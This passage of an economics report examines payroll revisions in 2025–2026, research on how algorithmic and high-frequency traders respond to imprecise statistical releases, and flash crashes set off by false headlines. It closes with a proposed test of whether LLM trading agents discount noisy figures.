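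The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) put the final benchmark revision at −862,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent, before seasonal adjustment. Sheehan's *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000* gives −898,000, apparently the seasonally adjusted version. The year before, the BLS had changed its preliminary estimate of −818,000 (Congressional Research Service, 2025) to a final −598,000. Both preliminary estimates overstated the downward revision, by 220,000 jobs in the first year and 49,000 in the next. The BLS published the latest final figure in February 2026 with the first estimate for January, so the price response to one can't be separated from the response to the other.

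### The missing month

A federal shutdown closed the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The BLS never collected the October household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. Employers could still report their October payrolls afterwards, and on 16 December the BLS published the figures for both months, a loss of 105,000 jobs in October and a gain of 64,000 in November.

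The October loss came from the federal government, which shed 162,000 jobs as employees who had accepted a deferred resignation offer left its payroll. Private employers added 52,000. According to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Economy Adds 64,000 Jobs in November but Loses 105,000 in October*, economists had forecast a gain of 45,000 for November and made no official estimate for October, though most expected a drop. A program that trades on the difference between the reported figure and the forecast therefore could not calculate one for October.

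Fox Business' *US added 64K jobs in November after losing 105K in October* reported a November unemployment rate of 4.6 percent, against an expected 4.4 percent. The rate had moved by about 0.2 points since September, less than the 0.26 needed for statistical significance. That threshold is usually 0.21, but it was higher because fewer households had answered the survey and the weighting formula had lost a month of data. The BLS has since revised the November rate down to 4.5 percent. Zacks' *Jobs Come In at +64K in November, Unemployment +4.6%* (2025) reported that share futures fell and bond yields rose after the release. Yields usually fall on weak employment news, so traders may have been responding to the better payroll figure for November, or to something else.

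The shutdown also gave the BLS extra time to collect reports, so it had about 74 percent of its active payroll sample for each month, more than it usually has at first publication. The BLS still revised the October figure down by another 68,000 in the next release, although the revision was only 14,000 before seasonal adjustment. The extra time had brought in most of the late reports, but it did not prevent revisions from the seasonal factors, which the BLS recalculated a month later.

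### The revisions and disputes of 2026

February had the largest revision of the 2026 months given here. The BLS first estimated a loss of 92,000 jobs, which was within the margin of error. According to Money Tracker Daily, it now estimates a loss of 156,000, which is outside the margin. A trader who discounted the first estimate, following the worked model, would have been further from the later estimate than one who took it at face value. Discounting reduces errors on average but sometimes increases them.

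The July figure caused more argument. On 7 August the BLS reported a loss of 23,000 jobs, which the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd described as a surprise drop. On 4 September the agency revised this to a gain of 21,000. A podcast called the revision doctored, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *July Printed −23,000 Jobs, Revised to +21,000* (2026), a machine-written comparison of twelve outlets' coverage. The change of 44,000 was about a third of the sampling margin. The BLS then lowered the July figure to −10,000, reversing most of the increase that the podcast had called doctored. Estimates on both sides of zero would be expected when the true change is small relative to the error.

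The September estimate swung as widely. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised it from 29,000 to 60,000, and the same release added 53,000 to the August estimate. A month later, the bureau cut the September estimate to 3,000.

That last cut was part of the 4 December release, whose surprise of −96,000 is this report's running example. 刘 (2026), in *美国11月非农就业岗位萎缩*, reported for the Xinhua news agency that ten-year Treasury yields fell clearly and the dollar weakened. Traders also became slightly less confident that the Federal Reserve would keep raising interest rates. The unemployment rate in the same release fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, so the two surveys gave opposite signals about the labor market, and bond yields evidently moved with the payroll figure.

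On 28 August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) put the benchmark revision for March 2026 at only −79,000 jobs, or 0.1 percent. Larger errors had partly cancelled, as the survey had overstated retail employment by about 155,000 and understated transportation and warehousing employment by 135,000. The dollar rose that day despite the negative revision, according to FXStreet's *Nonfarm Payrolls benchmark revision to lower US employment by 79,000* (2026).

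Nobody appears to have attributed any of these price moves to AI agents. Commentators attributed the August 2024 sell-off to the carry trade and fear of a recession, and the fall on 1 August 2025 to the revisions and the tariffs. Robinhood did not let customers connect agents until May 2026, so its agent accounts had no part in the earlier episodes. They could have taken part by December, but individual investors do little of the trading in Treasuries and currencies, where the clearest moves took place. The lack of attribution is weak evidence either way, because public price data do not show what kind of trader placed an order. Rule-based programs almost certainly traded on all of these reports.

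### Have first estimates become less accurate?

Critics of the BLS often attribute the large revisions of 2025 to a long decline in the number of employers who answer its surveys. Response rates have indeed fallen. O*NET's *Summary of Response Rate Experience to Date* (2021) cites a review of four voluntary BLS employer surveys, whose initial response rates ranged from 64 to 73 percent in December 2013 and from 58 to 62 percent six years later. The payroll survey's rate fell from about 60 percent before the pandemic to the low 40s in 2025. (This is lower than the 74 percent collected during the shutdown because it also counts employers who never agreed to take part.) The sample has also shrunk slightly, from about 666,000 worksites in early 2023 to 622,000.

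As a measure of accuracy, the next table shows the average size of the revision between the first and third estimates, whether up or down. The 1979–2003 figure is the agency's own. The others are averages of its yearly figures, except the 2025 figure, which is calculated from the eleven months with both estimates.

| Period | Average revision, first to third estimate |
|---|---|
| 1979–2003 | 61,000 |
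| 2004–2014 | 45,000 |
| 2015–2019 | 29,000 |
| 2020–2021 | 156,000 |
| 2022–2024 | 42,000 |
| 2025 | 58,000 |

First estimates are less accurate than they were in the late 2010s, when they were unusually good, but no less accurate than in the last decades of the twentieth century. An average revision of 61,000 was also a larger share of employment then, because employment was much smaller. If falling response rates were the main cause, revisions should have grown steadily, but they shrank in the 2010s while response rates were already falling.

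The size of the revisions depends on which estimates are compared. The San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context* tracks only the change from the first estimate to the second. By that measure May 2025 was accurate, with a revision of 5,000, but the third estimate cut the figure by 125,000. Errors caused by employers who never report show up only in the benchmark revision. That revision was 0.4 percent of employment for March 2024 and 0.5 percent for March 2025, against a ten-year average of 0.2 percent. The preliminary figure for 2026 is 0.1 percent, so these three years do not show a trend.

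The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) warns in *Household and establishment survey response rates* that response rates are a poor guide to bias. The agency told the statistics blog that published *Survey Statistics* (2025) that adjusting for employers' size and other characteristics had not significantly improved the revisions in earlier work. This suggests that the missing employers do not differ much from those that responded in those respects, though they could differ in others.

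The direction of the revisions did change in 2025, when the third estimate was lower than the first in all eleven months. If each revision were as likely to be up as down, the chance of this would be about one in two thousand. That figure overstates how unusual 2025 was, because neighbouring revisions share seasonal factors and the year was singled out only in hindsight. Revisions were also lopsided in 2008, when eleven of twelve were downward as the economy collapsed, and in 2021, when eleven of twelve were upward as it recovered. In 2024, six were upward and six were downward.

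Revisions therefore seem to go in the same direction for months at a time, particularly around turning points. Unlike the revisions to gross national product that Mankiw and Shapiro studied, they look at least partly predictable in such periods, so a trading agent with a fixed coefficient would make the same mistake month after month.

Job gains for 2025 fell from an initial 1.21 million to 116,000 after all revisions, according to a chart by the financier Steven Rattner that reinheitsgebot (2026) posted in October in *Most U.S. Economy's Reported Job Gains for 2025 Disappeared*. The initial figure matches the sum of the monthly estimates in the BLS table. The chart shows a much smaller cut for January to September 2026, from 730,000 to 612,000, and later releases have raised that total to 639,000.

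In Britain, response to the Labour Force Survey, the household survey behind the UK unemployment rate, fell much further, from nearly 40 percent before the pandemic to about 17 percent in the summer of 2023. The low response led the Office for National Statistics to stop publishing the survey's main estimates that October and substitute figures based on tax and benefit records. It resumed publishing the estimates in February 2024 with new weights and labelled them as still in development. In the meantime, traders and the Bank of England paid more attention to the monthly count of employees from tax records, but the first estimate of that count is also preliminary. In June 2025 the office reported that the number of employees had fallen by 109,000 in May, and a month later it revised the fall to 25,000.

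## How computer traders have reacted to scheduled releases

Price moves on a single day, such as 1 August 2025, reflect tariffs and other news as well as the jobs report. To isolate the effect of the releases, economists average over a hundred or more of them and look only at the minutes around each one. Some of these studies test whether prices respond less to unreliable figures, and others examine what changed as computers took over the trading. None of those described here does both.

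### Treasury futures and the precision of the jobs report

The most direct evidence on discounting comes from Treasury bond futures, contracts to buy or sell US government bonds later at a price fixed now. *Bayesian Learning in Financial Markets* (Hautsch and Hess, 2007) tested whether the prices of these futures move more on a precise payroll figure than on an imprecise one. The 2004 version of the paper used 128 releases from January 1991 to December 2002, with prices recorded every two minutes from 8:22 to 9:52 a.m.

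They needed a measure of precision for each release, and the published sampling margin barely changes from month to month. They turned to the revisions instead. The size of past revisions, together with the time of year, gives some indication of how large the next one will be, so a statistical model fitted to revisions since 1980 can forecast its variance. As a measure of how uncertain traders were before the release, they took the spread of analysts' forecasts. Together these give

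π = V(forecasts) ÷ [V(forecasts) + V(revision)]

where V(forecasts) is the variance across analysts and V(revision) the expected variance of the next revision. This is the worked model's correct weight k*, with estimates in place of the true variances. Hautsch and Hess called a release precise if its π was at or above the median and imprecise if it was below.

A payroll surprise of a given size moved bond prices almost 50 percent more when the release was precise. Most of the reaction came in the first two minutes, and it was over within four. The difference remained after allowing for the bond market's tendency to react more to bad news, which for bondholders means unexpectedly strong hiring. An earlier study by Krueger and Fortson found very little effect of precision, but it used daily prices, and the rest of the day's news can easily hide such a short reaction.

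Traders discounted imprecise figures more than precise ones. It is harder to tell whether they discounted either kind enough, because a 50 percent difference in weight is consistent with weights of 0.30 and 0.45 or with weights of 0.80 and 1.20. The measure of precision also has weaknesses. A release can count as precise merely because analysts disagreed beforehand, and monthly revisions leave most of the sampling error in place.

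### Surprises that look too big to be true

In practice traders do not know how precise a release is, but the size of the surprise gives them some evidence. Suppose the true surprise has a standard deviation of 60,000 jobs, as in the worked model, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 30,000 in half of all months and 120,000 in the other half. The correct weight on the published surprise is 0.8 in a precise month and 0.2 in a noisy one. A published surprise of 50,000 probably comes from a precise month, and the best average weight is 0.57. A published surprise of 200,000 almost certainly comes from a noisy month, and the weight drops to 0.24. A published surprise four times as large therefore raises the best estimate of the true surprise only from about 29,000 to 48,000.

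Hautsch, Hess and Müller (2012), in *Price adjustment to news with uncertain precision*, looked for this pattern in the same futures market. The paper's 2008 version covers 161 releases from 1991 to 2005. The table shows the price changes in the first two minutes implied by that version's estimated coefficients. The paper measures surprises as percentages of total employment, so the job numbers here are rough equivalents for the period.

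| Payroll figure compared with forecast | Imprecise release | Precise release | One fixed coefficient for all releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225,000 below | +0.36% | +0.71% | +0.67% |
| 75,000 below | +0.31% | +0.32% | +0.22% |
| 75,000 above | −0.24% | −0.32% | −0.24% |
| 225,000 above | −0.74% | −1.22% | −0.69% |

The precision of a release made almost no difference to how far prices moved after a typical disappointing figure, but it doubled the move after a very disappointing one. When the release was imprecise, tripling the shortfall added only 0.05 percentage points to the price move. The theory predicts the same flattening for unexpectedly strong figures, but the estimates show much less of it there.

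The last column corresponds to a rule-based program with a fixed coefficient. After a large shortfall in an imprecise release, such a program would predict a move nearly twice as large as the one that occurred. For much of this period, floor traders at the Chicago exchange did most of the trading in these futures, so they did most of the discounting of imprecise releases. If programs with one coefficient have since replaced them, the difference in price response between precise and imprecise releases should have shrunk. Repeating the test on recent data would show whether it has.

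The results for revisions to the previous month also differ between the two samples. In the sample ending in 2002, Hautsch and Hess found no significant price response to these revisions. With three more years of data, the response became significant, but per job it was still less than a fifth as strong as the response to the headline. Even at that rate, the 258,000 jobs that the BLS cut from its May and June figures on 1 August 2025 would have moved prices about as much as a headline shortfall of 47,000, which is more than the actual shortfall of 37,000.

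### Share prices and later revisions

Prices might anticipate revisions if traders know something about the economy that the statistical agency does not. Gilbert (2011), in *Information aggregation around macroeconomic announcements*, compared the S&P 500's return on release days with later revisions to payrolls, GDP and industrial production. In expansions, returns tended to be higher on days when the new figure was later revised up, but this relationship reversed in recessions.

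According to *Market Knows Best*, an account of the research by the Foster School of Business at Gilbert's university, a revision of 100,000 jobs was associated with a release-day change in the index's market value of $10 billion in an expansion and $43 billion in a recession. The companies in the index were worth roughly $11 trillion in 2011, so the changes were about 0.1 and 0.4 percent.

Gilbert's explanation is that knowledge of the economy is scattered among many people. In his example, a steel manufacturer in Indiana knows his own output and orders and trades on that knowledge. A release prompts people to trade on what they know, and prices combine thousands of these pieces of information. In this account, an inaccurate statistic is still useful because the trading it prompts reveals better information than the statistic contains.

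But the worked model can produce the same pattern without any foresight. A positive error raises the published figure and leads to a downward revision later. In a recession, shares tend to rise on strong jobs figures, so returns and revisions move in opposite directions. In an expansion, a strong figure often lowers share prices because it makes higher interest rates more likely, so returns and revisions move in the same direction.

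*The Paradox of Macroeconomic Announcements* (Gilbert, 2009) summarizes an earlier draft and reports that the effect did not depend on the size of the surprise, which is some evidence against this simpler explanation. However, the summary describes one positive relationship, while the published paper has two opposite ones. The recession result also rests on few observations, because the 25 years to 2010 contain only about three dozen recession months. The share-price evidence for discounting is therefore weaker than the evidence from Treasury futures.

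Prices sometimes react to releases that contain no new information. The Leading Economic Index, a monthly US indicator, is a weighted average of statistics that are already public or easy to calculate in advance, so traders should give its release no weight. Yet Gilbert and colleagues (2012) found in *Investor Inattention and the Market Impact of Summary Statistics* that stock and Treasury futures reacted sharply to it between 1997 and 2009.

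In the Foster School of Business' *Influential Indicators*, Gilbert argues that investors' indifference to precision may be entirely rational, because the Federal Reserve also has to decide before the revisions arrive. *Is the intrinsic value of a macroeconomic news announcement...* (Gilbert, Scotti and colleagues, 2017) ranked US statistics by how much each helps to estimate current growth, inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate. These differences in usefulness explained a significant part of the differences in how strongly Treasury yields responded.

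This complicates the worked model's standard of correctness. The price of a short-term bond depends on what the Federal Reserve will do, and only indirectly on how many people have jobs. If officials took first estimates at face value, a trader who discounted them would misjudge the next interest rate decision. The argument is weaker for shares and long-term bonds, whose value depends on the economy years ahead. It also fails to the extent that officials discount first estimates too.

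### Computers enter the currency market

The currency market has an unusually good record of how computers changed trading. During the 2000s, banks traded euros, dollars and yen with one another mainly on a platform called EBS, which recorded whether each order came from a keyboard or directly from a computer. EBS began to allow computer trading in 2003. By the end of 2007, computers were on at least one side of nearly 60 percent of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading and about 80 percent of euro-yen trading.

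In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) used these records to study how similar the programs' strategies were and how the programs affected prices. The records do not identify individual strategies, so the researchers inferred similarity from who traded with whom. Suppose computers post 40 percent of the quotes and place 40 percent of the orders that accept a quote. If orders were matched with quotes at random, 16 percent of trades would be between two computers. But if the programs are all buying at the same moment, none of them will sell to another, and the share falls. In the 2013 draft, the researchers found fewer trades between computers than random matching predicts and took this as evidence that the programs' strategies were highly correlated.

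It is harder to tell whether the programs caused volatility, because volatility also affects the programs. Some may start trading when prices become unsettled, and others may withdraw. In an earlier version of their study, Chaboud and colleagues dealt with this by using the installed capacity for algorithmic trading on EBS, since banks and hedge funds presumably do not connect new machines in response to a single turbulent afternoon. If volatility rises with the part of algorithmic trading that capacity predicts, the programs are probably the cause. They found no evident causal link to higher volatility, and more algorithmic trading seemed, if anything, to reduce it slightly.

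The later version compared periods when algorithmic activity varied a lot with periods when it varied little, to separate the programs' effect on prices from the effect of prices on the programs. When algorithmic activity fluctuates more for reasons unrelated to prices, prices should show matching fluctuations only if the programs affect them. The method assumes that the strength of each effect stays the same across periods.

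The researchers applied this method to two signs of inefficient pricing. The first was triangular arbitrage. If a euro costs 1.40 dollars and a dollar costs 110 yen, a euro should cost 154 yen, and any other price allows a nearly riskless profit. The programs made such opportunities rarer, and the effect was larger when their strategies were more correlated. The second was a statistical link between successive price changes. If a rise makes a fall in the next moment more likely, part of the rise was excess volatility. The programs weakened this link too, but the correlation between their strategies had no statistically significant effect on it.

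These results concern ordinary trading more than release days, and the published paper limits its conclusion to the average day. Computers' share of the quotes that other traders accepted fell slightly in the minute of a payroll release and rose over the following hour. Market participants believed that programs built to react to economic data generated only a very small fraction of the volume in 2006 and 2007.

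One exception was 16 August 2007, when the yen rose sharply against the dollar at about 6 a.m. and again at noon in New York. Both times the computers as a group sold dollars heavily, mostly to people, while human orders to buy and sell nearly balanced. In the afternoon people began buying dollars and partly reversed the move. Market participants attributed the episode to investors closing yen carry trades, as in August 2024. Many programs had probably borrowed in yen for similar reasons and had to repay at the same time.

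### The first milliseconds after a release

Later studies, from a time when programs that read economic data had become common, looked directly at the moments after a release. *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (Chordia, Green and Kottimukkalur, 2018) examined S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index. According to a draft of the paper, titled *Do High Frequency Traders Need to Be Regulated*, the sample covered eighteen kinds of announcement, from 2008 to 2014 for the fund and from July 2011 for the futures.

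Prices responded within five milliseconds, and trading intensity rose more than a hundredfold. Profits from trading quickly were small for these markets, at roughly $19,000 per release in the fund and $50,000 in the futures, and they did not grow as trading became faster. Chordia and colleagues also found that the balance of buying and selling had become less informative. Traders who post quotes now change them as soon as the number appears, so the price can move before anyone trades at the old one.

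At this speed, fixed coefficients largely determine the first price after a release. A fast trader earns money by predicting the price a moment later, and gains nothing from knowing that the figure will be revised in a month. If programmers estimate the coefficients from earlier price reactions, the programs apply the market's past average discount for noise to every release, however precise it is.

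Scholtus, van Dijk and Frijns (2014), in *Speed, algorithmic trading, and market quality around macroeconomic news announcements*, found algorithmic trading less beneficial than the currency study did. They used every order for an S&P 500 fund on the Nasdaq exchange from January 2009 to December 2011. A delay of 300 milliseconds significantly reduced the returns from trading on the news. In the minute after a release, algorithmic activity increased trading volume and the quantity on offer at the best prices, but also increased volatility and reduced the total quantity on offer across all prices.

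*High-Frequency Trading around Macroeconomic News Announcements* (Jiang, Lo and Valente, 2014) also reports harmful effects in the Treasury market. High-frequency trading increased more than other trading around important news and made it harder for others to buy or sell, according to IR Impact's *HFT limits opportunities for other investors on breaking news* (2014). A thinner market strengthens the feedback in the worked model because the same sale moves the price further.

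Higher volatility in the first minute, however, may reflect faster trading rather than overreaction. Suppose a release justifies a rise of 0.4 percent. If the price climbs in four steps of 0.1 percent, volatility measured as the sum of squared changes is 0.04. If it jumps at once, the sum is 0.16, although the price rises by the same amount.

In the worked model, an overreaction to a measurement error lasts until the revision. A price that jumps to the wrong level in five milliseconds and stays there until the next jobs report would look efficient in a study that covers only minutes or hours. Such studies can detect trading that overshoots and quickly reverses, but they cannot show whether the programs give a preliminary estimate too much weight.

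### Language models and the missing test

All the trading data in these studies is from 2014 or earlier, so it predates LLM agents. Researchers have since used language models to classify central bank statements as pointing to higher or lower interest rates. This tests reading comprehension, and a model that does it well could still treat every payroll figure as exact. No published study appears to have directly tested whether LLM agents trade less on figures with larger known errors.

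Researchers could test this fairly simply by telling a model that true surprises have a standard deviation of 60,000 jobs, then showing it a reported shortfall of 100,000, once with a standard error of 30,000 and once with 120,000. The correct weights on the reported shortfall are 0.8 and 0.2, so the model's estimate of the true shortfall should be four times as large in the first case. If it gave the same answer both times, it would be ignoring the standard error. Running the test on many models would also show whether they make the same mistake. The releases would have to be invented or very recent, because a model may have been trained on text that includes the revisions to older ones. For example, the gain of 147,000 jobs first reported for June 2025 was later revised to a loss of 13,000.

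The currency market is the closest precedent so far for large numbers of similar trading programs, and correlation alone was not enough to raise volatility there, probably because many of the programs' shared trades corrected prices. For example, when many programs detect the same gap between three exchange rates, their trades close it. On 16 August 2007, however, the programs' trades to repay similar debts drove up the yen. LLM agents that all treated a noisy payroll figure as accurate would be closer to the August 2007 case.

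## Flash crashes and false headlines

When many programs trade the same way, prices can move much faster than the yen did in August 2007. In a flash crash, a price falls sharply and mostly recovers within minutes or hours. Prices can also spike and fall back, as they did in two of the four events in the table. Three of the events involved no economic statistic, so they are evidence only about how traders and their programs behave. In the fourth, in October 2014, weak retail sales figures came out an hour before the sharpest move.

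| Date | Trigger | Main move | What accompanied the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | Automated sale of share futures | S&P 500 futures down 5.1% in 13 minutes | A five-second trading pause |
| 23 April 2013 | False tweet from a hacked news account | Dow down 1% in about two minutes | Denials |
| 15 October 2014 | None identified | Ten-year Treasury yield down 0.16 points in six minutes | Large sell orders came into view |
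| 7 April 2025 | False report of a tariff pause | S&P 500 up more than 7% | A White House denial |

### 6 May 2010: a sale with no price limit

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with share prices already falling, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Press reports identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The company used a program set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

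High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very rapidly and hold little for long, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to the official findings quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). They also passed contracts back and forth among themselves, and in one burst of this "hot potato" trading they traded 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. The fund's program counted all of this as volume, so its 9 percent rule called for about 2,400 more sales, although hardly any new buyers had arrived. This feedback ran through trading volume, whereas in the worked model it runs through the price.

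By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

Some individual shares kept falling after 2:45. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level, and there were few buyers for these orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

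The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, jointly ran the official inquiry. Their staff identified the fund's sale as the main trigger, on a day when buyers were already scarce (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that earlier in the inquiry they had singled out a firm, apparently the same one, that sold but did not buy between 2:32 and 2:51. Prices fell for only part of those 19 minutes. The program had sold only 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and apparently sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, while prices were recovering, so the sale did damage only when few others were willing to buy.

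In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini account to examine why buyers ran out. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders based on their behaviour in the three days before the crash. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and even with the slower market makers the total stayed below 6,000. The relationship between the high-frequency traders' buying and price changes stayed the same during the crash. A 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, partly by taking the last few contracts on offer at each price, which their programs could do without malfunctioning.

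US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed.

### 23 April 2013: the hacked Associated Press account

Shortly after 1:07 p.m., hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell from 14,697 to 14,554 in about two minutes, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*. Oil prices and Treasury yields dropped too. Newsday reported a Reuters estimate that the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

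Prices stopped falling at about 1:10, before the Associated Press (2013) announced at 1:12 that the tweet was false. Some traders evidently already doubted the tweet, or thought that shares had become cheap. By 1:17 the Dow had regained its losses.

It is less clear who sold. Fortune (2013) raised the possibility of "high-frequency reading", since Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters were already selling news in a form that trading programs could process. But one provider of such a service told reporters that it excluded Twitter because Twitter was too noisy. The press release *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (Gambini, 2015) describes research by the media scholar Tero Karppi that attributes the fall to algorithms that search online text. The release bases this on the speed of the fall, which is weak evidence because people can sell within two minutes, and programs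 that follow only prices would have joined in without reading anything. An SEC commissioner said at the time that the agency was looking into the episode.

### 15 October 2014: a weak statistic and an unexplained swing

At 8:30 a.m., the Census Bureau published its advance estimate of September retail sales, a preliminary figure based on a sample of retailers. Sales excluding cars had fallen by 0.2 percent, while economists had expected them to rise by 0.2 percent. Staff of the U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies later reconstructed the day from trading records. They calculated from the previous two years of releases that a surprise of this size would normally lower the ten-year Treasury yield by about 0.02 percentage points. The yield fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes.

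The sharpest move came more than an hour after the release:

| Time | Ten-year yield |
|---|---|
| 9:33:19 | 2.02% |
| 9:39:39 | 1.86% |
| 9:44:35 | 1.99% |

A drop of 0.16 percentage points raises the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 1.4 percent, a large move for such a big market in six minutes. The yield ended the day at 2.14 percent, only 0.06 points lower than the day before, after moving within a range of 0.37 points. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, and all three had major policy news.

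The joint report judged that the retail figures had prompted the first fall in yields, though the reaction was far larger than the surprise warranted. It suggested that worries about global growth had made investors unusually sensitive to bad news. Many funds had also bet on rising interest rates with borrowed money and were buying to close those bets. But the report did not attribute the swing between 9:33 and 9:45 to the release, and found no single cause for that swing.

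There may still be an indirect connection. In the hour after the release, heavy trading used up many of the standing orders to buy and sell, and the firms that normally post such orders offered less. By 9:30 to 9:45, the quantity on offer was about 20 percent of its average for that time of day. The staff reported this sequence and said the shortage probably increased the effect of large trades, but they did not claim that the release caused the later swing.

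Principal trading firms, which trade almost entirely by computer and with their own money, accounted for 73.5 percent of trading in the ten-year note on the main platform as prices rose. Some of their programs bought aggressively as the price went up, adding to positions they already held, while others kept offering notes for sale. The group's net position barely changed. The staff thought the programs offering notes for sale had probably helped keep the price from jumping between levels without any trades. In almost 15 percent of the trading in those minutes, a firm traded with itself, perhaps because orders from its separate programs happened to be matched.

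The rise ended without a trading halt. The futures exchange displays only the ten price levels nearest the current price on each side. At about 9:39, some large sell orders in the thirty-year contract came within that range, and prices began to fall. Most of those orders never traded, so other traders may have changed what they did just because they saw them.

Only the first fall in yields resembles the worked model. If feedback alone turned a move of 0.02 points into one of 0.11, φ, the fraction of each move that triggers another, was about 0.82. But the extra movement could also have happened without feedback, if investors cared more about growth than usual.

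It is also doubtful that measurement error played much part. The Census Bureau's margin of error on the monthly change in total sales was about half a percentage point at the time, so sampling error alone could have explained a surprise of 0.4 points. But a month later, IHS's *Retail sales revive, but trend remains one of slower spending growth* still put the September fall in total sales at 0.3 percent, the same as first reported, and reported that a 0.3 percent rise in October had offset it. The figure seems to have been a fair account of one weak month, so any overreaction was to what that month implied about the economy.

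### 7 April 2025: a tariff pause that nobody had announced

Share prices were falling after President Trump announced new tariffs on most countries. On the morning of 7 April, Fox News asked Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett said only that the decision was up to the president. Almost two hours later, several accounts on X posted identical messages saying that Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China, according to NewsNation's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets*.

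Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange were cheering by about 10:12, according to Michigan Public (2025). About a minute later, the false report that Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause appeared on an account called Walter Bloomberg, which has more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News. CNBC repeated the claim on air, and Reuters published a headline that cited CNBC. The Dow rose 5 percent in seven minutes, according to the Daily Dot (2025). Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, wrote that the S&P 500 rose more than 7 percent and lost nearly all of that gain once the White House called the report fake.

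A trader who saw the post, the television caption and the Reuters headline might have counted three sources. All three repeated the same mistake, which Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traced to one person's misreading of Hassett's answer. By the formula for equivalent independent agents, three reports with a correlation of 1 equal one independent report. People made and broadcast the error. Programs may have done much of the buying, but news coverage of the day does not break down trading by type of account.

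Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5 percent that day. If a pause was worth the same on both days, the earlier rise of about 7 percent implies traders gave the rumour roughly a three in four chance of being true. This estimate is rough because some people probably bought just because prices were rising.

### False news compared with noisy statistics

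A false headline and a noisy statistic can both lead many traders into the same mistake at once. False headlines seem more likely to cause a crash because their errors can be much larger. A headline can falsely report an attack on the president or an airline's bankruptcy. The error in a jobs report has a standard deviation of about 75,000 jobs, and in the worked model an error of that size moves the price by only 0.75 percent, even if everyone takes the figure at face value.

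Headlines also arrive without warning, so traders can't prepare for a hoax as they do for a scheduled release. They know that the jobs report comes out at 8:30, and many withdraw their standing orders beforehand so that nobody can trade with them at an outdated price. On 15 October 2014, the quantity on offer in the Treasury market followed the usual pattern, dropping just before the retail sales release and recovering immediately afterwards.

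Dugast and Foucault (2014) modelled traders who can either act on news at once and risk that it is false, or check it first and risk that the price has already moved. In their model, more traders act at once when the news is more reliable. Suppose a true report will lower a price by 1 percent, a false one will eventually leave it unchanged, and a fast trader sells when the price has fallen by half a percent. The trader gains 0.5 percent if the report is true and loses 0.5 percent if it is false. The expected gain is 0.1 percent if the report has a 60 percent chance of being true, and 0.49 percent if it has a 99 percent chance. An official release therefore attracts more immediate trading than an anonymous post with the same content.

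But even when a figure certainly came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a trader can be wrong to take it at face value. In the worked model, an authentic jobs figure should get a weight of only 0.39, less than traders apparently gave the tariff rumour. Waiting for a second source before trading would help an agent avoid many hoaxes, but it would not protect the agent from measurement error, because every outlet reports the same official number.

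Statistical releases can also set off price moves sharp enough to trigger an exchange's automatic trading halts. *Breaking news* (2026) examined such cases in S&P 500 futures and found that prices mostly overshot the level the news justified. This is the closest evidence to a flash crash caused by a statistic, but it concerns the reaction to the published figure and does not show whether the figure was accurate.

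A noisy statistic usually misprices the market for longer than a false headline does, because the correction comes later. During the April 2013 hoax, the market was wrong by up to 1 percent for about ten minutes. In the worked model, an error of 0.61 percent lasts until the revision. If that takes a month, the error covers about 8,000 minutes of trading, and its size times its duration is roughly a thousand times greater than in the hoax. Far more people would buy or sell at a wrong price, although hardly any of them would notice. The agency also revises a jobs figure gradually rather than declaring it false.

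Even an outright denial does not always restore the price quickly. On 8 September 2008 a six-year-old article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced online, and readers mistook it for news of a new filing. The share price fell by as much as 76 percent within minutes before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading, according to the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. In the research behind that account, Carvalho, Klagge and Moench found that the shares did not return to the level their pricing model predicted until the seventh trading day. Other large airlines' shares suffered a lasting loss. The researchers tested several explanations for the delay and found support for none.

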